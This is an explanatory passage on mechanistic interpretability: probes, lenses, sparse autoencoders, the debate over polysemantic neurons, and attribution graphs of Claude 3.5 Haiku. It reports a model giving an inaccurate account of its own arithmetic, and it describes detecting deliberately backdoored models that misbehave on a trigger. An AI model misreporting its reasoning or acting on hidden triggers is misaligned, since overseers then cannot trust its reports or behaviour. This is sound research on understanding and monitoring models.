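The activation (5, 5) has a projection of 7 on the French direction from before. Subtracting that component leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of 0. The model then continues from the altered activation, and the researcher compares its performance with and without the concept. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses this test. One subtraction may not be enough, because a new probe can often find the concept along another direction, so the procedure trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats.

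If performance falls, the model probably relied on the concept, though the erasure may have damaged other concepts too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the model may still use the concept even if performance doesn't change, because it may hold a second copy or reach the answer another way. For example, when a message to the filter contains all three words, erasing "A and B" changes nothing, since C blocks the message by itself.

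Patching tests the same thing by inserting information. The researcher takes the part of one input's activation that lies along the probe's direction and uses it to replace the same part of another input's activation. If inserting this part from a French prompt into the activation for an English prompt makes the output more French, the inserted part contains information the model can use. The result depends on which layer and token position the researcher picks.

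Finding the information is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The detector used a direction computed as the difference between average activations for contrasting prompts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" Projecting new activations onto this direction separated triggered from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered case would rank above a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. A safety filter might need only this separation, even if the direction plays no part in producing the behaviour. But the triggers were planted, and the result may partly reflect how different these models' activations were in the two cases.

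### Logit lens and tuned lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's output step, the unembedding matrix, to the residual stream vector at a middle layer, and it needs no labels or training. This makes sense because each layer adds to the stream, so a middle-layer vector is already part of the sum that produces the final scores.

Repeating this at each layer gives a list of likely next tokens for every layer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B. The token C may first enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6, then rise to first place at the last layer. In other cases the scores stay nearly flat until the last few layers.

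Middle layers may store information in a form that the output step can't read, so a flat or meaningless reading doesn't show that the information is missing. Suppose the output vector for "Bonjour" is (0.8, −0.6). The activation (3, 4) has a strength of 5 along the French direction (0.6, 0.8), but the logit lens gives "Bonjour" a score of 0. If the later layers rotate the activation clockwise by 90 degrees, it becomes (4, −3) and the score rises to 5.

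The tuned lens is meant to correct for this. For each layer, it learns a matrix and a constant vector that transform the activation before the output step is applied. Training adjusts them to make the resulting probabilities as close as possible to those the full model gives for the same text. In the example, it could learn the rotation.

Because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, it can show that answer too early and hide the steps in between. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. Neither lens shows that the model uses the information the lens reads out.

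A newer variant, the Jacobian lens (2026), estimates how small changes to a layer's activation affect the last layer at the current and later positions, averaged over many prompts. It doesn't learn to match the final answer, and it comes closer to measuring an activation's influence on the output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings were most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Like the other two lenses, it displays single tokens, so it can't easily show a concept such as "photoperiodism" that a tokeniser may split into several tokens.

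### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from the activations themselves, whereas probes can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for and lenses can display only tokens. Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons were hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

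An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

The matrix *W* has one row for each feature, *b* and *c* are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, each of length 1:

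*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers over a large sample of activations to minimise the loss

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its weight, λ.

The dictionary usually has many more directions than the latent space has dimensions, which fits the superposition hypothesis that the model itself stores more features than it has neurons. Many combinations of directions can then rebuild the same activation, and the penalty determines which is preferred. Suppose a dictionary for our two-dimensional space contains (1, 0) for "plural", (0, 1) for "past tense" and (0.6, 0.8) for "French", with *b* at zero. The activation (3, 4) could be 3 units of "plural" plus 4 of "past tense", or 5 units of "French". Both are exact, but the strengths add up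 to 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so "French" has the lower penalty.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of a concept. With λ = 1, representing the activation as exactly 5 units of "French" gives a total loss of 5. Using 4.5 units adds a squared error of 0.25 but lowers the total to 4.75. Newer designs address this shrinkage. Top-*k* SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set anything below it to zero.

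Bricken and colleagues applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and mostly analyzed one with 4,096. They argued that a typical feature was easier to interpret than a neuron and that the features explained a non-trivial part of the layer's work. Training used only the activations, not their effects on the model's output, so those effects could serve as a separate check on what a feature meant. But they found no simple measure of whether an SAE was working, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that people can understand the features.

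An SAE returns numbered features without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model describes what those texts have in common. They then need to test the description on other examples, because the texts with the strongest activations may make the feature seem more coherent than it is.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), from the same group at Anthropic, scaled the method up to one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some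 also responded to images, though the SAEs had been trained only on text. The larger SAEs had many inactive features. In the largest, about 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

To test their labels for four features, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well about 1,000 activating examples matched each description. Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, but weaker ones were less specific. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they included other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers chose the four features for their straightforward meanings, so they aren't a fair sample of the dictionary. The ratings also measure only whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The researchers found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present,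 so a monitoring system that relied on a well-labelled feature could miss many cases.

Anthropic hasn't released Claude 3 Sonnet's weights, so outside researchers study open models instead. Llama Scope (2024) provides SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For models above 10 billion parameters, Barez and colleagues name Gemma Scope (2024) and Gemma Scope 2 (2025) as the main open resources. These cover Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, and both use the JumpReLU design. Such releases save other researchers from training their own SAEs. However, Barez and colleagues report that designs with better reconstruction at a given sparsity don't reliably do better on later tasks, so progress on the training objective may be weak evidence of progress in understanding models.

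### Finding a concept, showing its use and stating the rule

Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a representation contains a feature from the claim that the model uses it, and they complain that the literature often confuses the two. A probe, a lens or an SAE can support the first claim, but the second needs an intervention that changes the output in the predicted way.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature has passed both tests to some extent. It is active on text about the bridge, and raising its strength makes Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge. The second result shows that the feature can affect the output, but not how much it matters in ordinary use, because its strength was raised far above the usual level. A feature's label can also suggest more than the evidence supports. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception, but cautioned that a model that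 represents the concept of lying need not be able to lie, or actually do so.

To state the rule, we have to say how the concept combines with others to produce an output. Suppose we know that a filter uses two concepts, "A and B" and C. We still don't know whether it blocks messages that contain either concept or only those that contain both. We could find out by testing all four combinations of the two concepts being on or off. This quickly becomes impossible for an LLM, because 300 features that are each on or off have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, even if we ignore how strong each feature is.

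Researchers know how information is read out at the last step, because the output scores are a linear function of the final vector. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the logarithm of the odds depends on the final vector's dot product with the difference between the two word vectors. A feature in a middle layer passes through many non-linear layers before that step, and researchers can't learn what those layers do with it just by labeling its direction. They can investigate this by training transcoders, which approximate a feed-forward layer's computation with sparse features, and tracing how the features affect each other.

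## Are the concepts found in latent space the model's own?

Neurons are part of the model, so anyone who inspects its weights finds the same ones. An SAE's features come from a second network and depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose and how heavily training penalised active features. Researchers accepted this because neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to label, but in October 2026 one researcher who had argued against using neurons said that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence.

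### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The Alignment Forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that neuroscientists discussed such neurons in the 1960s. The best-known artificial example is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, where one neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

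In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed that some neurons match one clean feature but that this seems rare in large language models. To explain this, they proposed superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to store three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so each active feature disturbs the readings of the others:

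| Active features (strength 1) | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network replaces negative readings with zero, it recovers a single active feature perfectly. With two active features it recovers half of each, and with three it recovers nothing.

Whether three features should share two neurons as overlapping directions depends on how often the features occur together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on only about 0.03% of inputs. The average squared error is then about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 if two features get a neuron each and the third is dropped. But if each feature is active on half of all inputs, overlap does slightly worse than dropping one (0.56 against 0.50). Superposition therefore suits features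 that are rarely active, and most of the things a text could be about are absent from any given text.

In this arrangement the first neuron responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the others. If we rotated the three directions together by any angle, the readings would stay the same, but each neuron would respond to a different mixture. The main argument for SAEs was that, if networks work like this, we learn almost nothing from which features share a neuron, and researchers have to find the directions before they can study the network.

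However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Two neurons can represent two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons, and the directions are at right angles, so the network can read each feature without interference. The things a neuron responds to may also be related in a way nobody has noticed.

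### The cat-and-car neuron again

Nick Cammarata argues for that last possibility in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

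These extra cases are better evidence for the V-shape label than its neatness, because someone who knew the neuron only as "cats and cars" would not have predicted the fox or the pool table. But the V shape may not fully describe the neuron either. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

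Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who examines the neuron only after training, "iy" and "do it yourself" seem unrelated. Under superposition, a network represents unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time, whereas in recursive generalization each addition is related to something the neuron already detects.

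Cammarata withdraws a second piece of evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread across neurons for dogs in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to retrieve. He now says no later neuron reads that combination. He adds that it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another.

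The essay's most informative evidence comes from retraining. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions that varied 300-fold in size. If superposition were the main way to save space, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars, while neurons in larger networks specialised in particular kinds of car.

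Unlike relabelling a neuron, this comparison could have produced evidence against Cammarata's view, but it isn't decisive. In the example with three features, dropping a feature was better than overlapping when features were common, so a small network without superposition doesn't refute the theory in general. An image classifier also has far fewer concepts to store than a language model. And *easy to interpret* is a judgement, which in this essay is mostly Cammarata's own.

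*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the same network and split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. This doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's argument, which is mainly about the late layers. A successful split also doesn't prove that the parts were unrelated. An SAE could divide a V-shape detector into one feature for cat faces and another for car fronts, and both would look sensible.

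### How many language-model neurons have one job?

For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It counts neuron "poles" rather than neurons. In Qwen and many other current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

SiLU(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*)

Here *h* is the vector that enters the layer, and *g* and *u* are the neuron's learned weights. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, so the first number acts as a gate. The second number can be positive or negative, so when the gate is open, the neuron either adds its output vector to the stream or subtracts it, and each of these is a pole.

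Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures are for poles rather than neurons, so a neuron that activates positively for French and negatively for football would count as two poles with one job each, although most people would call the neuron polysemantic.

The figures also depend on how weak an activation the audit counts. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that including weaker activations mostly adds related things, and that the percentages are only a rough guide. In smaller sets that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he puts the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

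GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now reckons about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. The margin of error for that sample is only about four percentage points, but the two percentages measure different things. The 2023 project had a language model write an explanation of each neuron, then scored how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron with one main meaning can still get a poor score if the explanation is badly written or leaves out the weaker activations.

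Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, makes the same complaint about comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen, which is also a different model. He still calls the essay a solid and meaningful contribution. Some of the rise must come from better tools, since GPT-2 XL's neurons haven't changed since 2019, but nobody can say how much without using the same measure both times.

### What counts as one thing

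Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron shows why people can disagree about this. We can explain how it came to respond to "do it yourself", but someone who knew only that it detects "iy" would not have predicted that response. Whether the neuron has one meaning or two depends on whether its responses need to share a history or a description.

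Cammarata says in the essay that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, because it may mean only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. One neuron in a frontier model responded mostly to "pr", but also to long strings of encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. He thought the mixture was arbitrary until he decoded the strings, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" again. He accepts that some neurons represent two or three things, but he cares about why those things share a neuron, since a network may treat as similar what people regard as different.

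The "pr" case is persuasive because "pr" is so specific. But investigators who keep looking for a common feature will usually find one, and a vague description can fit almost any set of examples. So they should accept a unifying description only if it predicts the neuron's behaviour on text they haven't seen.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports tests of this kind on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors. In the first test, setting the weakest 92.2% of these units' neuron activations to zero on every run increased the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's focus on strong activations, although a small average increase could hide a large effect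 on rare inputs.

Tigges and colleagues then classified neurons by what they do instead of by the topics that activate them. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

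AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A judge model that saw only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, so the result is weak evidence that the descriptions are precise. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "places in the United States" would probably work almost as well as "Colorado".

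In a harder test, the judge simulated the neuron's activation token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired after the neuron was switched off. The descriptions also let the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These results are much better evidence than a list of sensible labels, because a wrong description would have failed the tests. However, they apply to strong activations, and the missing 27% shows that even there the descriptions are incomplete.

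testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the work but points out that nobody outside the major laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. The post also recalls that one purpose of reverse engineering models was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations.

### Mixed inputs, single outputs

A neuron could respond to unrelated inputs and still have only one effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs. But in both cases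 it raises the score of "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

A neuron always adds the same output vector, multiplied by a positive or negative number. If the vector combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would have to add both together. Shone and Dunlap interpreted the vectors with the Jacobian lens and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers.

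The result suggests that researchers overestimated polysemanticity partly because they looked only at inputs. But the lens displays single tokens, and a token can hide a distinction. "John" the apostle and "John" the software are the same token, and a person reading the neuron might still want to know which one the model had in mind. (The rest of the model has to keep them apart, since the two questions call for different continuations.)

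### Features in a network that has learned nothing

If neurons are more readable than people thought, there is less reason to use SAEs, but the features SAEs find could still be the model's own. One way to check is to apply SAEs to a network that has no concepts to find.

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on transformers with random weights. An automated system then labelled the features and scored how well each label predicted when its feature would be active. The scores were similar to those for SAEs from trained transformers. Since a random network has learned nothing, a high score can't by itself show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

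The result makes sense because the structure comes from the text, and the network only passes it on. A random embedding table still gives each token its own vector, and random layers can leave those vectors distinguishable. An SAE can then find a direction for a common token such as "the", and the label "active on the word *the*" predicts perfectly when that feature activates. The researchers also considered whether random layers might add superposition.

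They didn't conclude that every SAE feature is an artefact. Some features from trained models clearly come from learned computation, and a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures is hard to explain by a single token. The problem is with averaging scores over a whole dictionary. If thousands of features respond to single tokens, the average will be high whether or not the model has learned anything more abstract.

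Some researchers call results like this "dead salmons", after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which experimenters put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan tests so many spots that some will look active by chance. With 100,000 spots and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, about 100 would. The salmon's apparent activity disappeared when the experimenters applied the standard correction for the number of tests.

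One argument is that every interpretability method should have to produce better results on the real system than on a null model, a version of the system that lacks whatever the method is supposed to find. Researchers would run the whole procedure on both and report the difference. Hewitt and Liang apply the same reasoning to probes with control tasks.

The choice of null model determines what the comparison can show. A network with entirely random weights tests whether training matters at all. A network with trained embeddings and randomised later layers tests whether those layers contribute anything, which is a stricter standard for a feature found in the middle of the model. A feature that fails the comparison isn't necessarily false, since a trained model also needs to represent the current word.

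### What the penalty puts in

An SAE can also distort concepts that really are in the model. Suppose a model uses the direction (1, 0) for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for "snake". The activation for "sun" is (1, 0), and the activation for the word "snake" is (1, 1), because the word has both properties. Two dictionaries, each with two features, can rebuild these activations exactly:

| Dictionary | Strengths for "sun" | Strengths for "snake" | Total for "snake" |
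|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty adds up the activation strengths, so training favours the dictionary in the bottom row. There, the feature for "starts with S" is active on "sun", "six" and "silver" but not on "snake", because the snake feature also encodes the first letter. Researchers call this absorption. Anyone who labelled the feature "starts with S" would wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the first letter of "snake". The model represents it in the same way as for every other word, and the exception comes from the sparsity penalty. A linear probe trained to find words that start with S could recover the original direction.

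Feature splitting is a related problem. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones, so a single feature for cars might become several for different kinds of car. Cammarata describes something similar in InceptionV1, but there the neurons became more specific because the network itself grew. With an SAE, the model hasn't changed, so the number of car concepts we find depends partly on the dictionary size we chose. All of them may correspond to real differences between activations, but we can't tell from the dictionary which level of detail the model uses.

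An SAE's dictionary also depends on its random starting weights. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same settings, but from different starting weights, learn dictionaries that only partly overlap. This could be fairly harmless if each dictionary is an incomplete list of real features. For example, if the activations contain three equally important features and the dictionary has room for two, leaving out any one of them adds the same reconstruction error, so which one is left out depends on the starting weights. But several different sets of directions might reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the model might use none of them. A feature that appears in every run is a better candidate for a concept the model uses than one that appears once, but the token features of a random network might also appear in every run.

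Finally, an SAE leaves out part of every activation. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet missed as much as 35% of the variance, but that percentage doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour is missing. For example, if one coordinate of an activation is always 10 or −10 and another is always 1 or −1, with both signs equally common, an SAE that captures only the larger coordinate explains 99% of the variance. If the next layer uses only the smaller coordinate, the SAE has missed everything that matters to that layer. A large error can also have no effect on later layers. To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model's predictions become. A complete set of neurons has no such gap, because together they give the feed-forward layer's output exactly.

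### Where learned features and neurons coincide

Some learned features correspond to individual neurons already in the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found this for many features of transcoders, which are sparse approximations of feed-forward layers. Each of these features read from and wrote to nearly the same directions as a single neuron, and was active at the same times.

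The remaining features look less like the model's own. They varied from one training run to another, and they didn't match the layer's Jacobian, which describes how its output changes when its input changes slightly. A transcoder can produce nearly the right outputs on ordinary text but respond differently to small changes, and then its features are not the steps the layer uses to compute its output. The remaining features still represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did. A feature can therefore be meaningful to a reader and correspond to something real in the text without being a unit of the model's computation.

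This makes neurons the better starting point for feed-forward layers, at least where they work as well as learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that the most active neurons account for most of the layer's computation and are about as interpretable as transcoder features. It also cites work from 2026 in which circuits of raw neurons were, in some settings, as sparse and faithful as circuits of learned features.

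Neurons don't help researchers interpret the residual stream, however, because its individual coordinates need not mean anything. Researchers have to choose directions instead, and they still need the tests with null models and repeated training runs.

Knowing what a neuron responds to also doesn't reveal what the model does with it. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both neurons could be labeled accurately, but nobody would find the plan without working out how the two combine.

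## Can latent features explain a particular output?

An attribution graph shows which features are active on one prompt and how they influence each other and the output. Anthropic researchers published two companion papers on these graphs in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to make them, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. For some prompts, the graphs reveal intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer and that LIME and SHAP can't find.

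### A more readable copy of the model

To trace a computation, researchers need features that do the work of the neurons. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output, using only a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation of the third layer's output, for example, is

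*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

Here *a*₁ lists the strengths of the features that read from the first layer, and *D*₁₃ contains the vectors they write to the third. Training minimises the same kind of loss as for an SAE, with the error summed over all layers.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. But the longer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, which the shorter one lacks. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the original model also has this reinforcement.

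Replacing every feed-forward layer with a transcoder's imitation of it gives a replacement model, which keeps the original's attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Haiku. With the largest transcoder for the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. We can't apply this figure to ordinary text, because the test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and many tokens in ordinary text are easier. We also can't apply it to Haiku, whose largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's.

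### From a prompt to a graph

A copy that often gives a different answer isn't much use for explaining a particular one, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention weights and normalisation scaling factors, and hold these fixed in the copy. They then add an error term at each layer and position, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there. This local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

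If attention and normalisation are held fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is its strength multiplied by a weight. That weight is the sum over all the routes between the two features through the residual stream and the attention heads. A feature is active if the sum of the influences on it exceeds its threshold.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 units from a Texas feature, 1.5 from a feature for naming a capital, and 0.5 from an error term, for a total of 4. If its threshold is 3, removing either the Texas or the capital feature switches it off, so it needs both. If its threshold is 1, either one is enough. The influences are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the "Austin" feature needs both inputs or just one. To find out, we would have to know the threshold, or remove one input and see whether the "Austin" feature stays on.

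A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They first convert each node's inputs into shares of the total, ignoring whether the inputs are positive or negative. In the example, the Texas feature supplies half of the input to the Austin feature. If the Austin feature then supplies 60% of the input to the output, the Texas feature has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 along that path. Each node's score is the sum of its influence along all paths to the output. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes.

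A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand. In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to different uses of the word, but only its first letter matters here, so they form one group. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tried produced all the groups they needed. Grouping by hand leaves room for an error that Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn about in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, which is that people may mistake an explainer's abstractions for the model's own.

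### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities, or worked out that the state is Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital both lead to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasoned in two steps, although it also used a shortcut.

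They tested this by changing the features' strengths in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

The best evidence comes from swapping the state. The researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. It also shows that the Texas features aren't just a by-product of reading "Dallas", since replacing them changes the answer in the way we would expect from their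 label. Some swaps, in which the replacement wasn't a US state, needed stronger activation to change the answer.

Not every result of such an experiment is independent evidence, though. The technique holds activations up to a chosen layer at values calculated from the intervention, so features before that layer respond to the intervention's direct effects as the graph predicts, even if the graph is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and reported the one where the intervention had the largest effect, which makes the results look stronger than if they had picked the layer in advance. But Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

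### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku also answers "36+59=" correctly, and the graph shows it doing two things in parallel. One path estimates the size of the sum. It leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and from there to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. It leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and then to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither is enough alone, but 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92. (Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a third path, of intermediate precision.)

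The model needs the intermediate "6 and 9" step because a feature adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and is active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature detected all sums of 5 in one step, and so was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions in different pairs, so their totals are just as high on average. The feature would therefore also be active for at least one of them, even though they add up to 4 and 6. The model avoids this by first recognising particular pairs of digits, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15.

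Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by reversing the sign of some features' strengths. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The two-path account is therefore better at predicting which part of the answer will change than at predicting the new answer.

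When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They made a graph for the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. The model had described the method taught in schools rather than the one in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. The graph leaves out part of the computation, so we can't be sure the model never carries a digit. But the interventions show that the two paths affect the answer, and the model's explanation doesn't mention any estimate of size.

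Arithmetic also allowed an unusually thorough check of the labels. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could record each feature's activity on all of them. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had thought the "6 and 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5. The labels in the Dallas graph had no comparable check, and features for vaguer concepts such as "harmful request" are probably harder to label than arithmetic ones.

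### How often does it work?

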